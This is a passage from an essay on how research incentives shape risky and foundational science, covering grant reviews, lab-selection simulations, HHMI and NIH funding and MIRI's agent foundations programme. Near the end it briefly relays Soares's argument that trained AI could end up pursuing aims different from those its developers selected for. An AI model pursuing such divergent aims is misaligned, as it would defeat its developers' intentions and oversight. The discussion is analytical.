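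Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The closest and most distant reviewers differed by about one point. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the researchers could conclude that expertise caused the difference. They found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own interests, and think that experts notice more flaws.

The researchers could not assign novelty at random, because it is part of the proposal. To measure it, they had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated what fraction of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. They had enough background information to study this in 689 of the 2,130 pairings. On a straight-line estimate, adjusted for such things as topic, length and the applicant's publications, the most novel proposals scored about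 2.7 points below the least novel. The relationship was not really a straight line, though, because a little novelty raised scores and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge ideas that do not fit their existing knowledge. If so, adding reviewers will not help, because they tend to make the same mistake. But the researchers could not rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores were fair.

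Later studies of real funders had similar results. According to the review in Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), *The geography of novel and atypical research*, applicants with a record of risky research were less likely to win European Research Council grants, and scientists who did novel research also fared worse in a Swiss programme. In Japan, projects with competitive grants were more novel on average than those with internal funding, but only among high-status researchers. Among low-status researchers they were less novel, so already being established seems to help, as in quantum foundations.

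### Slow recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed research articles from 2001 in every field. They called an article novel if its reference list included two journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave it a higher score if those journals had little in common. One of their examples is a paper in which Peter Klein and colleagues reported that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps control which genes are active. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. The discovery led other researchers to study the drug as a cancer treatment.

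In a 2016 summary of the same work, Wang and colleagues reported that only 11% of about a million articles were novel at all. They compared the most novel 1% in each field, which they called highly novel, with similar articles that had no new pairs. Over 14 years, the highly novel articles had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field. Their citation counts also varied more, and the journals that published them had 18% lower impact factors (a measure of average citations).

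Recognition also came late. Highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first three years after publication, and more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. Much of the recognition came from other fields, which may not help an author whose own department decides on promotion.

This affects the break-even figures, because Foster and colleagues counted citations for only three years. If articles about new chemicals follow the same pattern, a longer count would favour risky projects more. A jump could then be worth the risk over a whole career but not for a researcher whose contract ends in three years, as in the invented example at the start.

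These data do not measure foundational work directly. A paper that redefined the gene but cited only the usual genetics journals would have a novelty score of zero. Foundational papers may well take even longer to gain recognition, as Bell's did (for three years, only Bell cited it), but these data cannot confirm that.

### Careless laboratories that multiply

A field can also change because some laboratories train more of the next generation than others. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) modeled this process in a computer simulation of 100 laboratories.

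Each laboratory has a power, *W*, which is its chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and an effort, *e*, from 1 to 100, which is how carefully it works. Careful work takes longer, so the chance that a laboratory starts a study in a given round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. But it also prevents false alarms. The chance of finding an effect that does not exist is

*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

One in ten new hypotheses is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. These figures follow from the formulas when power is 0.8:

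| Effort | Chance of starting a study | Chance of a false alarm | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

At the end of each round, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten more, and the one with the most credit from publications starts a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Careless laboratories publish more papers, so they start more new laboratories. When power stays fixed, effort falls steadily from its starting value of 75 and false results come to dominate the literature, although nobody cheats or even tries to publish more.

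Smaldino and McElreath then let the simulated laboratories repeat one another's studies. If a finding failed to replicate, the original laboratory lost 100 times the credit it had gained. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. Most careless laboratories lost credit this way, but a few escaped by luck and had the highest scores of all. Because the program chose the highest-scoring of ten laboratories, these few affected the outcome more than the average laboratory did.

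Some evidence fits this account. In 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences, studies had on average only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve between 1960 and 2011. Competition for jobs has also increased. France's national research centre hired evolutionary biologists with an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. But studies may have stayed small for other reasons, such as their cost.

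Smaldino and McElreath add that people who want to work for years on complex questions may end up without jobs. Their simulation does not test this, because all its hypotheses are equally hard. It only compares careful and careless ways of testing them. John Wentworth tells a similar story about AI alignment.

### When theory protects careful work

The result depends on the assumption that effort improves how laboratories test hypotheses but not how they choose them. Stewart and Plotkin (2020) dropped this assumption in *The natural selection of good science*. In their model, a laboratory that makes more effort also spends time on theory and earlier research, which raises the chance that its hypotheses are true from 1% towards 25%.

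Careful science can then survive without any replication. If a careful laboratory cuts its effort slightly, it picks worse hypotheses but still rejects most of the false ones, so it publishes less. But if effort starts low enough, it keeps falling, because a laboratory that accepts nearly every hypothesis doesn't need good ones.

Stewart and Plotkin also gave every laboratory hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true, without requiring any work to get them. Effort collapsed again. This counts against the hope that better foundations will reform a field by themselves. Everyone can use a clear definition or a sound general theory once it exists, so it resembles the hypotheses given to every laboratory more than the private effort. It would still help, since even a laboratory that accepts every hypothesis would be right 25% of the time instead of 1%. But in this model, only theory that a laboratory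 has to work for gives careful laboratories an advantage.

### Risky laboratories and their students

O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, adapted the simulation to test whether the same process would eliminate risk-takers, since they fail more often. At the start, each laboratory is equally likely to be conservative or risky. Conservative laboratories succeed in 80% of rounds and earn 1 unit of credit each time. Risky laboratories earn more for a success, but their chances of success vary and are all well below 80%. Between a quarter and a half of them, depending on the settings, never succeed.

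In one set of runs, risky laboratories took over the community as often as conservative ones, even though they earned an average of about 0.5 units per round, compared with 0.8 for conservative ones. A risky success was worth 10 units, but few risky projects succeeded. The best risky laboratories succeeded up to 18% of the time and earned up to 1.8 units per round. Only the most successful laboratories in each sample have successors, so a few very successful risky laboratories can make up for many unsuccessful ones.

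For the same reason, risk-taking took over more often when O'Connor increased the number of laboratories competing to found each new laboratory. This conflicts with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that fierce competition for jobs makes science more conservative. But the simulation leaves out young researchers' need to publish within a few years to get a job, which O'Connor notes might favour dependable projects.

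The outcome also depended on whether students inherited their adviser's success. Someone trained to document one species of salamander can document another, but Einstein's students could not expect to repeat his success. Risk-taking spread easily when students of risky laboratories inherited their adviser's success rate. When they drew a new rate at random, conservative laboratories usually won unless the rewards for risk were very large.

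Foundational work probably suffers from this problem more than most. Any mathematician's students could learn Cantor's new definition of infinity. His own students would have an advantage if they could find the next such definition, but that ability is much harder to teach.

O'Connor offers the model as an account of how science could become conservative, not as evidence that it did. The other simulations also show only what follows from their assumptions, and small changes to those assumptions can reverse the result, as Stewart and Plotkin's change did.

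### Copying theories that look successful

Scientists also learn from colleagues in other laboratories. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated what happens when scientists copy whichever theories appear to work best. Each of their 2,301 simulations had 20 to 200 scientists exploring an artificial world with patches of regular pattern surrounded by noise.

Each scientist runs experiments, shares data with others, and fits a small neural network to the results. This network is the scientist's theory. Sometimes one scientist copies parts of another's network. Scientists are more likely to copy when their own theories fit the available data badly, and more likely to copy from those whose theories fit it well. Louis and Dubova varied the strength of this preference, from nearly random copying to copying almost only the theories that seemed best.

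Because the researchers had built the world themselves, they could measure a theory's perceived success separately from its actual success. Perceived success is how well the theory fits the data that scientists have collected, and actual success is how well it predicts new points from the part of the world it is meant to explain. Scientists in every kind of community overestimated their theories, and they did so by more in worlds with more variables.

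A stronger preference for apparent success made theories look better on average but barely changed their average actual success (a correlation of −0.05, where 0 means no relationship). The effect was much larger at the extremes, where the worst quarter of theories improved (0.36) and the best quarter got worse (−0.57). Copying helped people abandon bad theories, but it also led them all to similar ones, so fewer people explored alternatives that might have been better.

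Louis and Dubova then searched by computer for the settings that made theories look as successful as possible. The best settings were strong copying and the most flexible networks, which can fit noise as well as real patterns. Compared with communities given random settings, these communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success.

This depends on scientists being unable to tell a good theory from one that merely fits existing data. Kitcher's self-interested scientists spread out over different methods partly because everyone could recognise the right answer once somebody found it. The simulated scientists also hold only one theory at a time, and everyone in a community copies others in the same way. A real field usually includes some people who ignore fashion, and scientists can hold on to an unpopular idea while working on something else.

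If the model is roughly right, the damage would be greatest where one excellent theory matters more than many adequate ones. This is true of foundations, because a field needs only one good definition of a limit, and a hundred mediocre ones can't replace it.

### Whether biomedicine takes too few risks

There is a fairly good case that incentives discourage novel work in biomedicine. Reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores, recognition came late, and safe projects probably earned more citations in the first few years. The simulations suggest why caution might persist even if individual scientists were willing to take risks, though O'Connor's also shows how risk-taking could spread.

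It is harder to say whether the field would gain from more risk, but it might, since novel work seems to have large spillovers. Wang and colleagues compared highly novel articles with ordinary ones that had the same number of citations, and found that the novel ones had 26% higher odds of being cited by an article in the top 1%. Committees that only count citations give researchers no extra credit for this.

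But these averages cover only projects that someone thought worth doing, got funded and finished. The risky projects that scientists now avoid or reviewers reject may be worse. To learn how much worse, a funder would have to support a random sample of rejected proposals and keep track of the ones that produced nothing.

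## Grants with longer horizons: Howard Hughes investigators and the NIH

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of success. The NIH awarded the grant but advised Capecchi to drop the third project. But he put nearly all his effort into it, knowing that he would lose his funding if he did not have strong results in time. By 1984 he had them, and the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

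Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* but suspect it is unusual, since most people in Capecchi's position would have had good reason to avoid risky work. They wanted to know whether scientists take risks more often when a funder gives them more time and tolerates early failure.

### Two ways to fund a biologist

The usual NIH grant for a single laboratory, the R01, lasts three to five years. It pays for a particular project, and applicants have to plan their experiments far in advance. Reviewers often want preliminary results before they will fund anything, and they are unforgiving at renewal.

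The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds "people, not projects". In the 1990s it usually appointed scientists, who stayed at their own universities, for five years at a time. They could abandon a failing idea and start on another. At renewal they submitted only their five most notable papers, so a long list of minor publications did not help. If HHMI dropped someone, it kept paying for two more years while they looked for other money.

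Azoulay and colleagues checked whether HHMI was as forgiving as it claimed. HHMI ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. How much a scientist had published since the last decision made no clear difference to renewal at the first review but mattered a good deal at the second.

### Manso's model of exploration

These terms resemble those that Gustavo Manso, one of the three economists, had recommended on theoretical grounds. Manso modelled a researcher who can use a familiar method or try a new one whose chance of success is unknown. At first the new method seems less likely to work, but the researcher can only find out whether it is better by trying it.

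A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the terms of funding affect a researcher's choice between a familiar method and a new one. The familiar method succeeds half the time in each of two periods. The new method has a 35% chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds. Otherwise it always fails, and the researcher goes back to the familiar method for the second period, if the funder allows one. Over two periods, the familiar method produces 1 success on average, and trying the new one first produces 1.025, which is slightly better for science. Suppose the researcher earns 1 for each success that the funder rewards.

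| Terms of funding | Average earnings from the familiar method | Average earnings from trying the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward every success, stop funding after an early failure | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Reward every success, continue funding regardless | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Reward only late success, continue funding regardless | 0.50 | 0.675 |

If an early failure ends the funding, the researcher does better with the familiar method. Continuing the funding after an early failure is just enough to make the new method the better choice. Rewarding only late success makes the new method much more attractive, because the researcher then gains nothing by using the familiar method in the first period.

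The late reward also discourages idleness, which a patient funder cannot easily distinguish from bad luck. A researcher who did nothing in the first period and then used the familiar method would earn only 0.50. With a guaranteed salary and no reward, they would lose nothing by idling.

Manso's scheme only works if researchers believe the funder will keep supporting them after an early failure. The funder may then be tempted to replace them with someone more promising, and researchers who expect this will choose the familiar method from the start. Manso also recommended prompt feedback, so that people waste less time on bad ideas.

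Such terms can also encourage too much exploration. If the new method's chance of being sound is 30% instead of 35%, trying it produces 0.95 successes on average, fewer than the familiar method. But a researcher rewarded only for late success would still try it, because it raises the average number of late successes from 0.50 to 0.65. A funder can therefore change what researchers do without making the field more productive.

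### Finding a fair comparison

Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI had not chosen these scientists at random and the economists had no list of the runners-up, they compared the appointees with 393 winners of early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. Panels similar to HHMI's, made up of senior scientists, chose the prizewinners for their promise, but the prizes were small, one-off grants, so the winners still depended mainly on the NIH.

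When HHMI appointed them, the HHMI scientists had already written an average of 8.5 papers that were among the most cited 1% in the life sciences, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. The economists therefore left out four HHMI scientists whose records no prize winner could match, and 45 prize winners who had little chance of an HHMI appointment. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed over time. The table shows three estimates of how many more papers the HHMI scientists published, each from a different method, and the economists preferred the last.

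| Type of paper | Comparing the groups, without matching | Comparing changes over time, without matching | Comparing changes over time, with matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Most cited 25% | 67% | 24% | 31% |
| Most cited 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Most cited 1% | 162% | 44% | 97% |

All three methods show the largest difference among the most cited papers, but the size of that difference is uncertain. Only 69 HHMI scientists remain in the comparison, so the margin of error around the 97% estimate is wide, from roughly 23% to 215%.

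For three years after the appointments, the two groups produced papers at about the same rate. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. Someone who evaluated the programme after three years, the length of a short R01, would have concluded that it had no effect.

### More failures and newer topics

HHMI scientists had more papers than the prize winners that outdid their own previous best, but they also had 35% more flops. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a "flop" if it ranked lower in citations than everything its author had published before the appointment. If HHMI had simply picked better scientists, those scientists should have had more successes and fewer flops.

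The flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem, because the HHMI scientists published more papers overall. In the matched comparisons, they wrote about a quarter more papers and about a third more flops, so flops made up only a slightly larger share of their work. The two groups also did not clearly differ in how many of their papers fell in the least cited quarter of the life sciences, though scientists this successful write few such papers.

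The evidence on topics is more convincing. The economists compared the keywords on each scientist's papers before and after the appointments. On average, 8.5% of HHMI scientists' later keywords had also appeared on their earlier papers, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners, and the gap remained after matching. HHMI scientists also worked on newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

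NIH reviewers seem to have liked this work less. HHMI scientists' R01 grant applications received an average score of 178, compared with 162 for the prize winners, on a scale where 100 is the best. This fits Boudreau and colleagues' finding that reviewers mark down very novel proposals. But HHMI scientists may also have put less effort into their applications because they already had funding.

### Stars, money and prestige

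Matching can only account for what the economists could measure. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that a panel of eminent scientists might recognise someone who is about to try something new before there is any sign of it in print. They point out, though, that scientists need a nomination from their university to be considered by HHMI, so people who like risk cannot simply put themselves forward.

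A bigger problem is that HHMI's research budgets were generous, and per dollar its scientists published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. Larger NIH grants on the usual terms might have produced some of the same gains. The change of topics is harder to explain by money, though money can also pay for the equipment and staff that a new subject needs.

Prestige probably explains little of the result. If an HHMI appointment made other scientists more likely to cite someone, it should also have raised citations to papers the person had already written. In a separate study, Azoulay and two other colleagues found only a very modest increase in those citations. But a famous programme may attract better students. The 73 HHMI scientists trained 83 people who later won one of the early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained only 90.

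Even if HHMI's terms caused the whole difference, the study cannot show how much was due to the length of the appointments, because HHMI offered time, freedom, detailed feedback and money together. It also chose only exceptional people, and its feedback takes up a lot of eminent scientists' time. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for ordinary researchers or for a much larger programme. The package probably did lead established biologists to explore more, but the study does not show that the NIH could get the same effect by adding two years to its grants.

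### What professors say they would do

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, used hypothetical grants to separate the effects of a grant's length and size. They surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of a random amount between $100,000 and $2 million, lasting a random period between two and ten years. The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

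Doubling a grant's length lowered the share of professors who chose to work faster by about 4 percentage points. On average, length had no clear effect on whether they chose riskier projects, but doubling it raised interest in risk by about 7 points more among professors with tenure (a permanent post) than among those without it. A more realistic change, making a grant 15% to 30% longer or larger, changed the share choosing any strategy by only one or two points.

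An untenured professor with a ten-year grant may still face a decision about their job in three years. In the invented example at the start, a three-year contract made the foundational project worthless to the researcher, and a longer grant would not help if the contract stayed the same. Job security may also be why HHMI's terms appear to have had such a large effect, since most of its scientists had tenure or were close to it.

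In Myers and Tham's survey, professors given larger hypothetical grants were more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to start in new directions. Only 17% chose accuracy and reliability, and neither larger nor longer grants made them more likely to do so. Myers and Tham infer that researchers neglect accuracy because it goes unrewarded, not because they lack the means. The same may be true of clarifying concepts, which the survey did not cover. If so, longer grants alone would not produce much more of that work.

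In a second experiment, professors compared a shorter grant with a longer one and said how much money the longer one would need to offer to be equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant is proportional to

*A*^*γ* × *D*^(1 − *γ*)

where *A* is the amount, *D* is the length in years, and *γ* measures how much money matters relative to time. They estimated *γ* at about 0.77. By this formula, $300,000 over three years, the typical grant at these universities, is worth about the same to a researcher as $243,000 over six. The average professor would therefore give up only about a fifth of the money to have twice as long to spend it. Most probably expect to apply for another grant when the first one ends.

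Professors whose work needs less equipment and staff cared relatively more about time. People who work on concepts mainly need a salary and time to think, so a long, small grant should suit them. But of the roughly 222,000 grants from 2000 to 2012 that Myers and Tham examined, fewer than 1.5% lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million. They conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. This is another selection effect, and a funder could use it to attract people whose questions take a long time to answer.

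Only about 3% of those invited completed the survey, although they resembled the others in funding and publications. It also measured intentions, which respondents did not have to act on, while Azoulay and colleagues measured what scientists published.

A trial that randomly assigned real grants of different lengths would be more informative, but Myers and Tham thought it would be prohibitively expensive for them. A large public funder could afford one. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, proposed a Metascience Unit to study how it awards money. The unit would try longer grants to encourage intellectual risk-taking, as well as fast, flexible ones. NSF's research grants now last three years on average. In August 2026, NSF also promised more flexible award periods in new calls worth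 over $1.5 billion. Neither plan has yet produced evidence on whether longer grants change the research.

Longer grants also help less if researchers doubt that the money will keep coming. According to *Why U.S. science funding needs reform* (Vergano, 2026), the NIH unexpectedly terminated nearly 5,900 grants in 2025, and younger researchers were among the hardest hit. After that, researchers may see little difference between a seven-year grant and a three-year one.

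### Where public money is going

The National Science Foundation has been moving money towards technology. In 2022 it set up a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which helps turn research into products. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared TIP's budget in fiscal years 2024 and 2026 with the budgets of the six older research directorates, which cover biology, computing, engineering, geosciences, mathematics and physical sciences, and social sciences. Congress gave the foundation's main research account the same amount in both years, so the comparison shows how the foundation's priorities changed.

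| | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP | $618 million | $901 million | +46% |
| Six older directorates | $5,382 million | $4,522 million | −16% |
| Main research account | $7,176.5 million | $7,176.5 million | 0% |

Official documents confirm only part of this. The 2024 figures for TIP and the older directorates match NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*, and the following year's request gives the same total for both years. But that request, from April 2026, leaves the 2026 split between directorates blank. The 2026 figures for individual directorates therefore come from Widder, a longtime advocate for the foundation, who took them from its current spending plan. According to Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets*, biology lost $200 million, which is close to Widder's figure of 27%.

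The older directorates lost $860 million, and only about a third of that went to TIP. Most of the rest went to other parts of the foundation, including polar research and support services. Starting from 2024 also exaggerates TIP's growth, because its budget had just fallen from about $880 million. Compared with 2023, it had grown by only about 2%. But the shift is clear over a longer period. Widder calculates that since 2021, funding for TIP and the programmes it took over has risen 144%, while the older directorates have lost 17% before adjusting for inflation.

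Researchers may also have received much less than the plan for 2026 suggests. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the foundation withheld about a fifth of its main research budget over the past year.

The foundation's leaders describe their direction differently. In September 2026 its acting head wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) that it was "redoubling our commitment to foundational research". He meant research that lays the ground for new technologies, which is much broader than work on a field's concepts. The 2027 budget request would cut nearly everything. According to AIP, TIP would lose 43%, computing 63%, mathematics and physical sciences 67%, and engineering 75%. The foundation also plans to close its social science directorate. Under this budget, it expects to fund 7% of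 research proposals, down from 18% in 2025. Congress rejected a similar cut for 2026.

These figures are for basic research, and conceptual work is only a small part of it. In 2024, for example, more than a quarter of the budget for mathematics and physical sciences went to infrastructure, which includes telescopes. Budgets for whole directorates do not show whether the cuts would fall mainly on equipment or end many theorists' grants.

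## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's deconfusion programme

Howard Hughes investigators had more time than most biologists, but they still worked in a science with agreed methods and informative experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to do foundational work without either. It is a non-profit funded by donations, so its researchers had no students to teach, no tenure committee to satisfy and, for some years, little pressure to publish. If teaching, short contracts and paper counts keep people away from foundational work, MIRI should have been a good place to do it.

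The institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, but around 2003 it made alignment its focus. For some years it mostly wrote and spoke about the risks of advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that became one of its main funders, the institute changed its name in 2013 and turned to technical research.

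### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the plan in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work, done for the sake of AI alignment, on what agency, goals and rational choice are.

Soares and Fallenstein thought that tests alone could never justify trusting a smarter-than-human system, because a powerful search finds solutions its designers did not imagine. In one experiment, researchers used a program to evolve a circuit to produce a regular oscillation. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted an exact statement of the problem a system should solve, and a reason to expect that the system would solve it. Theorists could not give that reason until somebody had a design, but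 they could start on the problem statement at once.

Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because chess moves don't follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can build the whole tree, but after Shannon, programmers could say what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that applications often come before theory, as LeCun later argued about deep learning, but they thought some theory had to come first when mistakes could kill people.

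MIRI's researchers looked for problems that few other people were studying and on which they could make progress immediately. They left out program verification, for example, because it already had an active research community. One group of problems was about how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The researchers also studied how to reason about mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out, and this work led to the result that most impressed outsiders.

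### Probabilities for unproved statements

A person who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly say that the probability of it being a 7 is about 10%, but standard probability theory rules this answer out. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Since 1 + 1 = 2 is certain, the probability that the digit is a 7 must also be 100%. If the digit is not a 7, similar reasoning gives 0%. The theory can handle uncertainty about coins and weather, but it assumes that the reasoner already knows all of mathematics.

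*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners who have not worked out all the logical consequences of what they know. Every day the reasoner posts prices for shares in mathematical statements, while a slow process proves theorems one after another. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 10% means a price of 10 cents. Traders can buy or sell at these prices using any strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time, which means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are not. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can exploit its prices.

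Suppose a reasoner always set a price of 30 cents on a share that pays $1 if a given digit of π is a 7. A trader could sell a share, wait for a proof of the digit, and then sell a share in a later digit. Over 1,000 digits the trader would collect $300 and pay out about $100, and its profit would keep growing. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep its price at 30 cents. If there is no quick way to predict the digits, the price must approach 10 cents.

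A similar argument shows that the reasoner's price for each statement eventually settles. If the price of one statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, earning 20 cents each time without risk.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that logical inductors exist, by giving an algorithm for one. It lists all the permitted traders and pools them into a single firm. For each trader number *k* and each whole-dollar budget *b*, the firm runs a copy of the trader that can lose at most *b* dollars, and shrinks that copy's trades by a factor of 2^(*k*+*b*). Together, the copies can lose at most the sum of *b* × 2^(−*k*−*b*) over every *k* and *b*, which is $2. If one trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would make them too, since a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited and the other traders could lose at most $2.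 Each day the algorithm works out how the firm would respond to different prices and picks prices that leave the firm almost nothing to gain, which prevents the firm, and therefore any trader, from making unlimited profits.

Since at least 1950, philosophers and mathematicians had been listing properties that good reasoning about unproved mathematics should have. Many of these properties follow from this one rule about traders. For example, a logical inductor learns patterns in mathematical statements long before it can prove the statements, and it can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without running into the usual paradoxes.

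Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power very inefficiently and has no way to prioritise some questions over others. People also cannot calculate in general how long its prices will take to become accurate. If they could, they could test whether any statement is provable by waiting until a provable statement's price would have to be close to $1, then checking whether the price was lower. Logicians have shown that no general method for telling which statements are provable exists.

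In a 2018 post for MIRI, Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to. He valued it because a few years earlier nobody at the institute could write down even an impractical theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. Cantor's definition of infinity removed a similar confusion, but mathematicians then used it throughout their subject.

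### What the reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors, reviewed papers on five recent results that MIRI had chosen. Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

The reviewers mostly found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. One reviewer, however, thought few computer scientists could have written the paper on software that checks proofs about its own reasoning. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy granted $500,000,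 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It made the grant partly because it was unsure of its verdict, as few people were qualified to judge the work, and partly because few other funders would support it.

Soares had expected lukewarm reviews of two papers on mathematical uncertainty, giving one a 20% chance and the other an 8% chance that outside reviewers would think well of it. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. One described a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other a way to learn statistical patterns. The simplest methods for each were incompatible, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

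Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had argued in an email to Soares that progress in the field mainly meant conceptual clarity. The funder saw parts of this email before the reviews. Yudkowsky expected the most useful ideas to take about three paragraphs and to seem to a reviewer like something anyone could have thought of. He thought that where MIRI had a difficult proof, its researchers were still "flailing around".

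If reviewers would be unimpressed by good and bad work alike, their reviews should not count for much, and a funder needs some other way to tell the two apart. Soares admitted that the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choice of problems were very hard to explain, and hoped that outsiders could eventually judge those intuitions by MIRI's record of solving problems.

One adviser wanted research more like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well it will do. Soares thought such work was worthwhile but expected other people to do it anyway. He traced most of the disagreement to the questions of whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first and how hard it would be to make AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning. Reviewers could not settle either question by checking proofs. Events have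 gone against MIRI on the first question, since the most capable systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent.

The outside academics never saw the fifth result, logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and had asked the funder to keep confidential. The following year a highly regarded machine-learning researcher reviewed it very favourably. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* lists this review among the main reasons for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times as much per year as the previous grant. The funder's advisers were still sceptical on balance.

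In 2017, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build safe AI if they had little other alignment research to draw on, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for other approaches. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone find or fix a fault in a real AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which hardly anyone had applied. He was more hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

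Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas that researchers already had, and that the work of Thomas Bayes, Alan Turing and Shannon better showed what basic theory can do. He also compared early conceptual mistakes to the way the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, a decision from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws. But Bayes, Turing and Shannon are famous because their theories succeeded, so Dewey's comparison is fairer, though AIXI and its relatives are a very small sample.

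Despite his doubts, Dewey wanted somebody to fund the research because few others would, and he thought MIRI was about the right size. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI’s Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a similar defence, that MIRI was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring. In the invented example at the start, a 10% chance of success likewise justified one foundational project but not necessarily a second.

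### Soares's argument for deconfusion

In 2017 MIRI began a set of projects, alongside its agent foundations work, that used software experiments to develop and test ideas. Its researchers hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent that would be transparent from the start. Soares's 2018 post defending these projects is also MIRI's fullest argument for deconfusion.

Soares argued that people can build smarter-than-human AI without understanding it, just as evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet they use birth control. Developers who train a system by repeated small improvements could similarly end up with one whose aims differ from those they selected for. To prevent this, they would need precise ideas of what "optimization" is and how to aim it, and Soares did not think anyone had them.

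He also thought that researchers could not yet say exactly what the alignment problem was, and that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". Nobody needs to worry about a Go program taking over the world, however powerful its computer, because it considers only the board. Some of the danger seems to arise when a system reasons about the real world. A hunter-gatherer who believes in forest spirits does this and a chess program does not, but Soares could not define the difference. Exact statements can help, as when Bell's theorem turned a philosophical dispute into an experiment. Psychologists studying memory, however, began experiments with a crude concept and refined it as they went.

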